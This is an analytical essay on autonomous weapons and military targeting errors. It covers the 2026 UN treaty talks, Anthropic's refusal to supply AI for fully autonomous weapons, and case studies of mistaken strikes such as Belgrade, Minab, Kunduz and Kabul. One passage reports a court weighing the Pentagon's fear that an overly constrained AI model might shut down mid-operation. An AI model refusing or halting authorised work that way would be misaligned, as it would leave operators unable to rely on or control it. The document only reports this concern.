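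Campaigners hoped that the treaty's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, would turn the experts' work into law. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed binding negotiations, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reported. Ukraine, which uses drones heavily in its defence, was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

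The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. Diplomats told reporters that some formal sessions had been cancelled because of Russian objections over procedure. Some delegations also would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

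The talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. The UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said binding rules were still possible, A News reported. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Some observers and former military officials now want states to prepare for talks outside the convention, where no single country could veto the outcome.

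The conference president, Julien Thöni, said the next two years would clarify which weapons countries can prohibit and which they can only regulate. Both of the Red Cross's proposed bans are therefore still undecided.

### Anthropic's refusal on grounds of reliability

One can oppose fully autonomous weapons today without thinking that machine judgement is wrong in principle. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, took this position in February 2026. Its chief executive explained it in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.

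Amodei refused to supply AI for weapons that select and engage targets without any human involvement, arguing that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough and that the guardrails needed to oversee such weapons did not exist. He called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and said that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical" in future. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. He also supported the military's existing use of Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning.

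The Pentagon insisted on the right to any lawful use. Its spokesman, quoted by the German broadcaster DW, said it did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides' stated positions on the weapons themselves were fairly close. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) treats who sets the legal, ethical and safety limits as central to the dispute.

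In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously the Pentagon's fear that an overly constrained model might shut down and make an operation fail. In August a federal judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation under another law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views.

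An argument from reliability weakens as the technology improves. Amodei was describing the frontier AI models of February 2026, and he did not say how reliable a model would have to be. Harpy has never needed such a model, so the unreliability of those models is little evidence about Harpy. In the launcher case, Anthropic's position in February would have let Claude help analysts study the district but not choose the lorry.

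### Human error and lost links

Critics of the human-judgment view can object that people make mistakes too, as Heller's survey of the psychology shows, and that an operator may mistake the pipe lorry for the launcher just as a drone might. Requiring the operator's approval would then give up a good deal for an unreliable check, since the weapon can't attack at all if the enemy jams the link. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* adds that operator authorisation sacrifices one of the main benefits of autonomy, because human thinking can be slower.

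Supporters can accept that software may recognise a launcher better than a tired operator does, and still hold that a person should judge whether to attack it, using the software's answer if she wishes. If software mistook one civilian lorry in 200 for a launcher, and an operator wrongly approved one in ten of those mistakes, together they would pass one lorry in 2,000, though they would probably also let more real launchers go. If she simply accepted whatever the software proposed, the figure would stay at one in 200, so the argument depends on whether she really checks each target.

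Jamming is a harder objection to answer. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) uses the term "last mile targeting" for the part that AI may play when a weapon has limited autonomy or loses its connection to its operators. If the operator chose the launcher before the connection was lost, the weapon is only finishing her attack, and the Red Cross's proposals don't cover that case. If she had not, the proposals apply, but they don't require a permanent link. They require supervision as far as feasible, and otherwise a way for the weapon to destroy or disable itself. Under the proposals, a drone could therefore keep searching an empty desert for launchers after losing contact.

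In the district, the drone would have to hold off. The launcher might survive and fire on a town on the other side of the front, and supporters of human judgment should admit that risk. A commander may say that no further check was feasible once the link had failed. The Red Cross replies that her choice of weapon does not excuse a missing precaution if another available weapon or method would have made that precaution possible. That is a good answer when she has a crewed aircraft or a ground observer nearby. If she has neither, she must choose between an unverified strike and no strike.

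### Control during target research

Merel Ekelhof, who has studied how armed forces choose targets, thinks much of this debate focuses on the wrong person. In the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a guest post that does not represent the organisation's policy, she follows an F-16 pilot on a planned mission to bomb a military compound. Her wider research draws on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners.

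Before take-off the pilot receives a target package that describes the compound and gives its coordinates, the aim points, the expected civilian harm and the recommended bombs. The night is cloudy, with heavy rain. To "find" the target, the pilot flies to a position from which the bombs can reach it. To "fix" it, he would normally confirm it with his sensors, but he can't see through the cloud and relies on the aircraft's systems and the earlier validation. He loads the coordinates into the aircraft. The computer displays a suggested release time, and he presses the switch to release the bombs, which are guided by satellite signals. He does not gather intelligence or analyse the law at any point.

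Article 36 has argued that a person who presses a fire button on a computer's cue, without being aware of the situation, does not exercise real control. Ekelhof accepts that one could say this of the pilot, but one could also say that he made an informed decision, because he knew what the target was and what the bombs would do. She thinks it more useful to ask how the military organisation as a whole controls its targeting. Analysts, lawyers, planners and commanders each make some of the important choices, which she calls "distributed control". *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) argues that any analysis of human control should begin with the targeting process.

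For the radar station, the upstream view focuses on the target's intelligence file. An analyst with an eight-month-old photograph can ask whether anyone has recently intercepted emissions from the site. A lack of emissions would not prove that the army had moved out, since crews switch radars off, but it would be a reason to order a new photograph before anyone approves the strike. The commander also needs to know how sure the analyst is. American intelligence standards allow analysts to call something "likely" when they put its probability as low as 55 per cent, but a commander who reads that the building is "likely" a radar station may be much more confident than that.

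Armed forces are also already using AI most heavily in this early work. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how an American army corps used the Maven software to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. It also quotes an American admiral's assurance that humans will always make the final decision about what to shoot. Upstream critics would reply that the final decision can be no better than the material it is based on. Dorsey and Bo complain in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025) that scholars have paid much less attention to such software than to autonomous weapons. The American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 made the subject more urgent, and *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) opens with that strike.

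On this view, Anthropic's refusal protected the less important part of the process. Tech Policy Press's *The Problem with AI in War Is Much Bigger Than Anthropic’s Fight* similarly criticizes people who approve AI-selected targets in seconds.

### The weapon's own discretion

The upstream view applies less well to the launcher. Ekelhof argues that control is also distributed in dynamic missions, but the pilot's role in them may be very different. He may be given only the coordinates of an area to patrol, and he may not know what type of target he will meet. Other people then have to supply the missing information while the launcher is moving.

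A drone that searches for its own targets raises a more serious difficulty. The F-16 pilot did not look at the compound, but people earlier in the process had examined it and approved an attack on it. If the drone selects a lorry at 02:40, nobody has made a decision about that lorry. Ekelhof's case shows that a person need not watch a preselected target at the moment of the strike, but it gives much less support to a weapon that identifies its own targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini's objection to the Dutch proposal also applies here.

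Some supporters would answer that people can control the weapon's choices through the conditions they set. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that a weapon programmed to perform targeting tasks without direct human input could be lawful in many situations, if states followed steps like NATO's and people kept deciding when and how to use it. This is close to the category-and-area view, with better intelligence. With good research, the commander could learn which roads the pipe lorries use and decide to search elsewhere, but she still could not know what the drone would find.

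Ekelhof's own argument allows a better reply: the upstream view can add work for analysts without removing the operator. She describes the pilot's role as small but not negligible, and distributed control can include a person at the end of the process as well as at the beginning. In the hunt for the launcher, an analyst would find out which civilian lorries use the road and what they usually carry, and the operator would have that information when she looked at the vehicle.

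## How strikes on known coordinates go wrong

The pilot in Ekelhof's example could bomb a compound through cloud because other people had already identified and located it. A missile that simply flies to coordinates cannot correct an error in the file on the radar station. Many people regard such missions as among the safer forms of autonomous warfare because staff have time to study a building and a modern missile can hit a chosen part of its roof, but neither fact shows that the file is right.

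A report of a building's position stays true for decades, so planners can go on using it long after the army has moved out. Nobody is tempted to rely on an old report of a mobile launcher's position, because it may be useless within the hour, and the vehicle will probably still be a launcher next year.

### Location error

A weapon can miss for two reasons. Delivery error is the distance between where the weapon lands and the coordinates its crew gave it. Target location error is the distance between those coordinates and the target's actual position. If the two are independent, the typical miss is the square root of the sum of their squares.

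In a hypothetical example, a missile has a typical delivery error of 5 metres, and the coordinates for its target, a radar station, are off by 50 metres. The typical miss is √(5² + 50²), or 50.25 metres. A better missile with a delivery error of 2 metres reduces the typical miss to 50.04 metres, an improvement of only about 20 centimetres. The better missile is also more likely to destroy whatever is at the incorrect coordinates.

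Coordinates go wrong through ordinary mistakes. A clerk who types 30 minutes 30 seconds of latitude as 30.30 minutes, instead of 30.5, moves the recorded position by about 370 metres. Latitude and longitude also depend on a datum, a mathematical model of the earth's shape, so the same figures can mark places more than a hundred metres apart on maps that use different datums. If the target's recorded height is wrong by 30 metres, a weapon descending at 45 degrees lands 30 metres long or short.

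In December 2001, an American air controller near Kandahar, Afghanistan, reportedly changed the battery in his GPS receiver while directing a strike. When the receiver restarted, it displayed its own position, and he passed those coordinates to a bomber crew as the enemy's. The bomb struck the coordinates it was given, killing three American soldiers and several of their Afghan allies.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

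Sometimes the coordinates match a building exactly, but it is the wrong building. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, an American B-2 bomber dropped satellite-guided bombs on a building that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had identified as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The building was the Chinese embassy, and the bombs killed three Chinese citizens. The New York Times (2026) attributes the error to outdated maps and poor tradecraft, and reports that the military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site.

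The CIA had the right street address for the arms agency but no map that showed its building. An officer estimated the position from house numbers on nearby streets, using a technique that soldiers learn for finding distant objects in open country. He was off by about 300 metres. Staff checked the chosen site against no-strike databases, but these can go out of date just as target lists can, and they still had the embassy at the address it had left in 1996.

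One intelligence officer doubted the identification and telephoned colleagues about it in the days before the attack, but the building stayed on the target list. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told a congressional committee that database maintenance had "suffered in recent years as our work force has been spread thin". China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

### The school in Minab

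On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. The building had once belonged to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base next door.

Satellite images show how the building became a school. Between 2013 and 2016, The New York Times found, a fence went up between the building and the base, nearby watchtowers disappeared, and three public entrances opened. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, says the work to separate the two ended in about 2017. It also describes a 2018 image that shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website and years of activity online, according to The Business Standard's *Visual Investigation*.

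The United States did not update its record when the building changed. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of potential targets. According to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a Washington Post report carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer, every entry has a number and an agency responsible for keeping it current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the agency responsible for the Minab entry was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war.

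According to Bloomberg's sources, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and logged remarks about it, but the analyst's system was not connected to the main database, which still listed the building as a military facility. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that a separate surveillance tool detected the changes, but its findings never reached the database. Both accounts may describe the same episode.

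Planning sped up in the last days of February, when the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault. Officials told Bloomberg that this demand cut the time for finalising targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours. The Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list, although the DIA had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles. The DIA sent Central Command data that still coded the building as military, and officers there used it to create the coordinates. Officers are supposed to check old DIA data against newer satellite imagery. The New York Times reported in March that investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so.

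The site was entered into Maven under its old classification, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier wars, staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but much of that work took several minutes with Maven. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on the software and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added checks similar to those the personnel had expected.

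No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut a number of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Bloomberg's sources also describe a decision to exclude that team from planning. Civilian-harm reviews had become routine in recent years but were never compulsory. They include mapping the civilian surroundings, which seems like the right check for a school beside a naval base. However, the officials could not say whether a review would have raised questions about this site.

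### The missiles and the dead

Accounts of the attack differ on its timing and the number of missiles. According to Bloomberg, two Tomahawks struck the building and its grounds. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission also counted two hits on the school. The first struck the lower floor and the second, after a brief interval, struck the upper floor, where children had moved. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports three missiles, and says that after the first, the principal took pupils to a prayer room and called their parents.

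The provincial governor put the strike at 10.45 a.m., an hour after the first attacks on Iran, according to Amnesty International UK. A father told the Post that he reached the school at about 11.20, after a call asking parents to fetch their children. He said he heard one explosion, then two more within five or ten seconds. Nobody could have reconsidered after the first missile if the others came that quickly, but somebody perhaps could have if the principal had time to move the children and make calls before the next one hit.

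There is no final death toll. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, while independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. The investigative outlet Drop Site News also found at least 156 dead, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

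Other figures are higher. Iranian state media gave a total of 168, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, and Iranian officials said in March that at least 175 people had died. The New Arab reports that state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 people, but it may have mistaken the total for the number of children. The counts of 156 and 157 are likelier because they break down the dead most fully.

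### What is public about Minab and what is not

Anyone can check the physical evidence, since the satellite images are on sale. Human Rights Watch (2026) verified and analysed 14 videos and photographs from the aftermath. The UN mission concluded in its September report that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. It also called the attack a war crime, a finding the United States rejects. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

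Nearly everything known about what happened inside the American system, including the database entry, the analyst's 2019 remarks, the reliance on Maven and the missing civilian-harm review, comes from anonymous sources. The Pentagon has published none of the documents. Officials had finished nearly all of its report months earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, but The Atlantic reported that the cause still had no official explanation in late November. The UN mission does not fill this gap, because it cites civil society organisations for the view that outdated intelligence and other failures of verification were the most likely explanation (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*).

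Sources who spoke to several newsrooms over six months agree that the record was old, which is good reason to believe it, even if some of them spoke to more than one newsroom. They agree less about what planners thought the building was. The New York Times reports that the building's code marked it as a military target. One of the Post's sources said that somebody had identified it as a factory, while another knew that an arms depot nearby was a target but could not say whether planners had confused the two. The UN report, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, refers to intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If planners mistook the school for the depot, the Minab strike was partly a location error, like the one in Belgrade. If the supposed commander was the reason for the strike, somebody had relied on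 recent information as well as an old file.

The sources also differ on the software's role. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. By September, Bloomberg's sources were listing over-reliance on AI among the causes. Both accounts can be right, since staff may have relied on Maven to catch an error it did not cause.

CNN's account is harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's. CNN's three sources said the Pentagon's target-development platform issued alerts to re-verify old intelligence and officials ignored them for "expediency". Better software might have saved the school if no warning appeared, but if busy officials dismissed the warnings, adding more would probably have changed little, and a rule that stopped old entries from going forward might have worked.

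### The Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad

On 13 February 1991, during the Gulf War, two American stealth aircraft each dropped a laser-guided bomb on a reinforced bunker in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad. American planners had classified the bunker as a military command post. Hundreds of civilians were sleeping inside, many of them women and children. Estimates of the death toll range from about 200 to more than 400.

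The planners had examined this building fairly recently. They cited radio signals from the site, camouflage on the roof, a security fence and military vehicles outside as evidence that the Iraqi military had taken it over. They knew it had been a civil-defence shelter during Iraq's war with Iran in the 1980s, but they did not know that families were going there at night. The United States continued to maintain that the building had been a command post, but even if it was, the estimate of civilian harm had left out the people sleeping inside.

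The three buildings needed different checks. At Minab, a recent photograph and somebody willing to compare it with the file would probably have been enough. In Belgrade, a photograph of the embassy would have shown a large modern building that might also have passed for an arms agency's headquarters, so staff needed a correct list of embassies or somebody who knew the street. At Amiriyah, the planners needed to know who went in at dusk, because more daytime photographs of the roof might have made them surer of their mistake.

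A target file can be correct and current and still omit the people nearby. Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5* reports that an American strike on Kuhestak, a small Iranian port, killed five civilians at or near a wedding on 1 September 2026. The United States said its target was a communications tower. One of the dead was a 16-year-old boy who was riding his motorbike past the tower. Nobody has suggested that the tower was misidentified, and even an up-to-date record of it would not have shown that the boy was there.

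### How a target list goes out of date

No public source gives the rate at which sites on a target list change function, but suppose, for illustration, that it is 1 per cent a year. The chance that a given site has not changed is 0.99 after one year, 0.99 × 0.99 after two, and 0.99⁷, or about 0.932, after seven. About 6.8 per cent of the entries on a seven-year-old list would therefore be wrong.

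If analysts last checked 1,000 targets seven years ago, about 68 entries are out of date. Seven years is roughly the time between the 2019 remarks and the Minab strike. If they checked all the targets within the past year, about 10 entries are out of date, or fewer if many of the checks were recent. The weapon's accuracy does not affect these numbers.

| Share of sites that change function each year | Outdated entries per 1,000 if last checked 1 year ago | 7 years ago | 10 years ago |
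|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 34 | 49 |
| 1% | 10 | 68 | 96 |
| 2% | 20 | 132 | 183 |

Few of those 68 sites would be schools. An old barracks may be empty or house a different regiment, and a strike on it would waste a missile or hit a lawful target for the wrong reason. If one in ten of the changed sites now has civilians in it, the list contains about seven sites where a strike could kill civilians after seven years, and about one after one year.

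The 1 per cent could be too high or too low. Important sites get more attention than a random entry, so a list for the first day of a war may be fresher than the database it comes from. But the Guard's navy had been a low priority for analysts until planners suddenly prioritized it. Families who lose their homes in a war also move into empty buildings, including barracks that soldiers left when the bombing started, so a rate measured in peacetime may be too low by the second week.

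### The reply that there is time to look

People who favour preselected fixed targets can accept all of this and answer that staff have time to find such errors before launch.

The arithmetic supports them. If comparing a file with a recent image takes half an hour, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or ten hours each for 50 analysts. If they caught 90 per cent of the 68 outdated entries, about seven would remain. If they caught 99 per cent, fewer than one would remain. Analysts short of time could start with the oldest entries. These figures are also invented, but even if each check took four times as long, the work would be small compared with planning a war.

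Minab partly supports them too. According to Just Security, such an old file is hard to reconcile with the duty to verify targets, because the site was fixed, American forces could observe the area, and unclassified images clearly showed the site's change of use. The analyst's remarks had been on file for years. The United States also largely set its own deadline, because it helped choose the day the war began. The New York Times reports that officers sometimes do not verify information in the opening days of a war, but that is a weak excuse for a surprise attack on buildings that have stood for decades.

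But having time to check a target did not guarantee that anyone checked it. The United States had spent decades preparing targets for a possible war with Iran, a former senior official told the Post, and three people familiar with the vetting process said that older targets may not have been reviewed again. Analysts were adding hundreds of new locations in the last weeks, and an old entry marked as approved must have looked finished. In the Belgrade case, too, military planners assumed that another agency had checked the target.

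Fixed targets can therefore be safer, provided that someone is responsible for checking each one shortly before launch and has the power to take it off the list. This check works best when a change at the site is visible from outside. It does less to protect people in a shelter like Amiriyah, where they were out of sight, and almost nothing to protect a boy on a motorbike.

### The figures that would settle the question

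Nobody outside government can say how often fixed-target records are wrong. The outdated record for Minab became known because more than 150 people died there and the building stood in a town where others could film it. When a missile destroys an empty warehouse that used to be a barracks, there may be no investigation, and the strike may be recorded as a success. The Atlantic gives the Pentagon's figure of 13,000 targets hit in the first weeks of the war, but the error rate would be as low as one in 13,000 only if Minab were the only target with an outdated record.

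An audit would give a better answer. Auditors could check a random sample of database entries against current imagery and other intelligence, then publish the share that were wrong, broken down by the age of the last check and the type of site. If the true error rate is near 1 per cent, a sample of about 1,500 entries would usually measure it to within half a percentage point. Publishing these figures would not require the Pentagon to reveal where any target is.

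Three other figures would help. The first is the number of targets that staff removed from strike lists before launch because the file was wrong, with a record of how they found each error. A person familiar with Palantir's new checks told Bloomberg that the checks had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many, or how many entries the checks had examined. The second is the result of assessments after strikes, if assessors recorded what a building was being used for as well as whether the missile had destroyed it. The third is the rate of mistaken strikes on moving targets, counted in the same way, which is needed to test the claim that fixed coordinates are safer.

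The Pentagon's report on Minab could at least show when somebody last reviewed the entry, who was responsible for it and whether anyone dismissed an alert. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release. Negotiators were still combining the two drafts in October.

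## How people misidentify targets they are watching

An old target file may omit a school, but a crew watching the building on live video may see children go in. However, crews have watched civilians for hours and concluded that they were enemy fighters. Any claim that machines identify targets better or worse than people do is a comparison with this human record.

### The Kabul drone strike

On 26 August 2021, as American forces were leaving Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. The bomber belonged to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State (ISIS). American commanders expected another attack, and their intelligence suggested that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city.

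On the morning of 29 August, drone crews saw a white Corolla at a place that analysts had linked to ISIS-K and followed it for about eight hours. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American food charity. He gave colleagues lifts, ran errands and loaded containers of water to take home. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) reports that the people watching him saw evidence of a plot in someone "gingerly loading" a package, a stop at a Taliban checkpoint, and the opening and shutting of a gate behind the car.

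Late that afternoon Ahmadi pulled into the courtyard of his family home, and a drone fired a missile at the car. It killed him and nine relatives, seven of them children. Officials said they had destroyed a car full of explosives and cited a large second blast as proof. The Pentagon admitted its mistake on 17 September, after journalists had traced Ahmadi's day. Investigators thought the second blast had probably come from a gas tank.

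An Air Force review blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. It also found that a child was visible on the video about two minutes before the launch, though easy to miss for anyone not looking for one. The people conducting the strike had therefore both misidentified their target and failed to notice civilians. The Corolla had been a moving target for most of the day, but it had parked before the missile arrived, and the missile hit the car the crew had aimed at.

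### Why more watching can make a mistake worse

Suppose analysts start with odds of 1 to 1,000 that a particular white Corolla is carrying a bomb. They then see ten actions and judge that a bomber would be twice as likely as an ordinary driver to do each one. Doubling the odds ten times multiplies them by 1,024, so a bomb now seems about as likely as not. But if an aid worker is just as likely as a bomber to shut a gate or load a package carefully, the ten actions should leave the odds at 1 to 1,000. In this invented example, another hour of similar video would make the analysts more confident in their mistake.

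Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for information that supports an existing belief and to interpret ambiguous information in its favour. In September 2015, targeting staff decided that a villa in Mosul, Iraq, was an ISIS coordination centre, partly because men outside it opened and closed a gate for arriving cars. The staff saw no weapons, but they reasoned that ISIS fighters often keep their weapons out of sight. They therefore did not count the absence of weapons as evidence against their conclusion, though they would have counted rifles as evidence for it. The strike hit two homes and killed four civilians.

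One way to guard against misidentification is to ask what the same scene would look like if the people in it were a family. Huntley (2022), in *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process*, describes a similar habit from his years as a Navy lawyer advising American strike teams. He asked analysts for "specific and articulable facts" showing that a person or object was a lawful target, and he found that their answers often exposed gaps in the intelligence.

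The apparent results of a first strike can also mislead people about the next target. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) describes a November 2016 attack on a supposed explosives factory north of Raqqa, Syria. Operators saw white bags in a walled compound and took them for ammonium nitrate. They hit a truck that had left the compound and saw what looked like secondary explosions, so they got approval to bomb three buildings. A later review found no ammonium nitrate. The apparent explosions were reflections from a nearby building, and six months of imagery suggested that the compound was a cotton gin. The review counted two civilian deaths, while online reports at the time gave nine.

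A strike in Mosul three months later resembles the imagined case of the lorry carrying steel pipes. American forces had a report of a car bomb in a dark, heavily armoured vehicle. An air-support coordinator scanned the video and found a green car whose windows seemed to be covered. He identified it and the white car behind it as car bombs, although he had seen no armour. The first car was a blue Opel Astra carrying Majid Mahmoud Ahmed, his wife and their two children away from the fighting. Ahmed stopped at a junction to greet a friend, and the strike killed all four family members and three other people. The group on the pavement was visible in the footage, but nobody had mentioned it in the team's chat before the strike.

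### Narrow views and short deadlines

Drone cameras cannot see through roofs, trees or the tarpaulins that shade market stalls. Khan found that analysts sometimes relied on scans as short as 11 seconds to decide that no civilians were nearby. Longer footage can also mislead. Before a strike in Ramadi, Iraq, in November 2015, a crew had 17 minutes of grainy video in which a man dragged an "unknown heavy object" into a building. Analysts who later watched it on a 62-inch screen concluded that the object was a child.

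Some errors happened because the military did not understand how civilians behave in wartime. Military officials wrote that people would leave their homes when they heard aircraft, but families often gathered in one house. At Tokhar, a Syrian hamlet, about 200 villagers had spent every night for a month in four houses far from the front line. In July 2016 an American task force took the gathering for fighters preparing a counterattack, bombed it, and reported 85 fighters dead. Khan documented more than 120 dead villagers. The military's own investigation accepted that between 7 and 24 civilians might have died among the fighters.

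Civilians can also enter the area after a crew has released its weapon. Ignoring air resistance, a bomb dropped from 6,000 metres takes about 35 seconds to land. In that time a person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers about 50 metres, and a car at 40 kilometres an hour covers nearly 400. To see every car that could reach the target in time, the camera would need a view about 800 metres across. If the image is 1,000 pixels wide, each pixel then covers 80 centimetres, and a person seen from above may fill less than one. Zooming in to a view 50 metres across reduces that to 5 centimetres. The crew can then study the target in enough detail, but the approaching car is outside the image.

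A crew that zooms in on a target can miss civilians nearby. A second aircraft can solve this problem if its crew keeps a wide view. When American forces attacked an important ISIS figure at a funeral in Mosul in February 2017, they had two aircraft, but both crews zoomed in on him. The strike killed or injured two civilians. The review recommended adding another aircraft to watch the wider scene, but surveillance drones were scarce during the battles for Mosul and Raqqa. In another Mosul strike, a crew called off two weapon releases because civilians had come into view, then went ahead with a third and killed a man pushing a cart.

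### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), killing 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list, and MSF had sent the hospital's coordinates to American forces again a few days earlier.

The crew was looking for an Afghan intelligence headquarters about 400 metres away, which the Taliban had captured. According to Central Command's investigation, the aircraft had taken off early, before the crew received a full briefing or loaded the no-strike list. Its communications equipment then failed, so headquarters could not send the missing information. The crew also believed someone had fired a missile at the aircraft, so it moved to a more distant orbit, which made the sensors less accurate. When the crew entered the correct coordinates for the intelligence headquarters,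 the sensors pointed at an empty field.

The crew asked for a description of the building, and Afghan troops gave one through an American air controller on the ground. The crew searched by eye for a large compound that matched the description and found the hospital. When the gunship returned to its original orbit, the coordinates led the sensors to the real headquarters, but the crew stayed with the building it had picked out.

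About a minute before firing, the crew sent its headquarters the coordinates of the building it was going to attack. Nobody at headquarters realized that they were the hospital's coordinates. MSF phoned to report the attack 12 minutes after it began. Commanders took another 17 minutes to understand what was happening, and by then the gunship had stopped firing.

In Belgrade, planners had put the wrong building's coordinates into the file. At Kunduz, the coordinates for the intended target were right, and a missile that flew accurately to them would have missed the hospital. A person chose to attack the hospital, a fixed building, based on a verbal description that fitted more than one compound. The crew matched a building to that description, roughly as a weapon compares an object with a target profile.

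### Iraqi leaders located by telephone

For Human Rights Watch's *Off Target*, three researchers spent about a month in Iraq in 2003, shortly after the American-led invasion. They visited ten cities, examined craters and weapon fragments, reviewed hospital records and interviewed survivors and soldiers. They wanted to learn why civilians had died, and did not try to count all the deaths.

The United States acknowledged 50 air strikes on Iraqi leaders during the invasion, and none of them killed its intended target. Researchers studied four of the strikes and found that they had killed 42 civilians. American forces had located some of the leaders through the GPS chips in their satellite telephones, which gave positions accurate only to within 100 metres. A circle of that radius covers about 31,400 square metres, enough for about 78 houses if each house and its share of the street takes up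 400 square metres. A precise bomb would hit the house the planners chose, but they could not tell from the signal which house the telephone was in or who was holding it.

Planners used informants to narrow the search, but the informants were often wrong. The war opened with a strike on a farm in Baghdad where a source had placed Saddam Hussein. Aircraft dropped four 2,000-pound bombs on a reported bunker, and up to 40 cruise missiles followed. The bunker did not exist and Saddam was unharmed, but the attack killed one civilian and wounded 14. In Basra, bombs meant for General Ali Hassan al-Majid killed 17 civilians. Coalition forces captured him four months later.

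Human Rights Watch argued that competent assessments after the first strikes would have exposed the failure long before the fiftieth strike. A Pentagon official who had not yet read the study told Voice of America that killing key leaders could shorten a war. The chance of a shorter war is a reason to accept some risk, but a weak one when the method keeps missing the leaders.

The same researchers found that attacks on preplanned fixed targets had apparently caused few civilian casualties, but their other findings complicate the comparison with moving targets. They learned of only one case in Iraq in which aircraft had mistakenly attacked a civilian vehicle, although American pilots had bombed many civilian convoys by mistake in Yugoslavia four years earlier. The worst errors in Iraq came from hurriedly bombing buildings to hit individuals who could move.

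### The Pentagon's casualty files

The largest body of evidence comes from the Pentagon's assessments of reported civilian casualties. The journalist Azmat Khan used requests and lawsuits to obtain 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments from the air war against ISIS in Iraq and Syria, covering September 2014 to January 2018. The military had rated 216 of them "credible", meaning its strike had more likely than not caused civilian casualties. Khan's team at The New York Times visited the sites of 60 credible cases and about three dozen others. At 35 of the credible sites, they found the exact point of impact and interviewed survivors.

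| Cause | In the military's credible cases | At the sites reporters visited |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentifying civilians as fighters | 4% of cases | 17% of incidents and nearly a third of deaths and injuries |
| Failing to detect civilians | A fifth of cases | 37% of cases and nearly three-quarters of deaths and injuries |
| Civilians entering after release | More than half of cases, but 10% of casualties | No figure |
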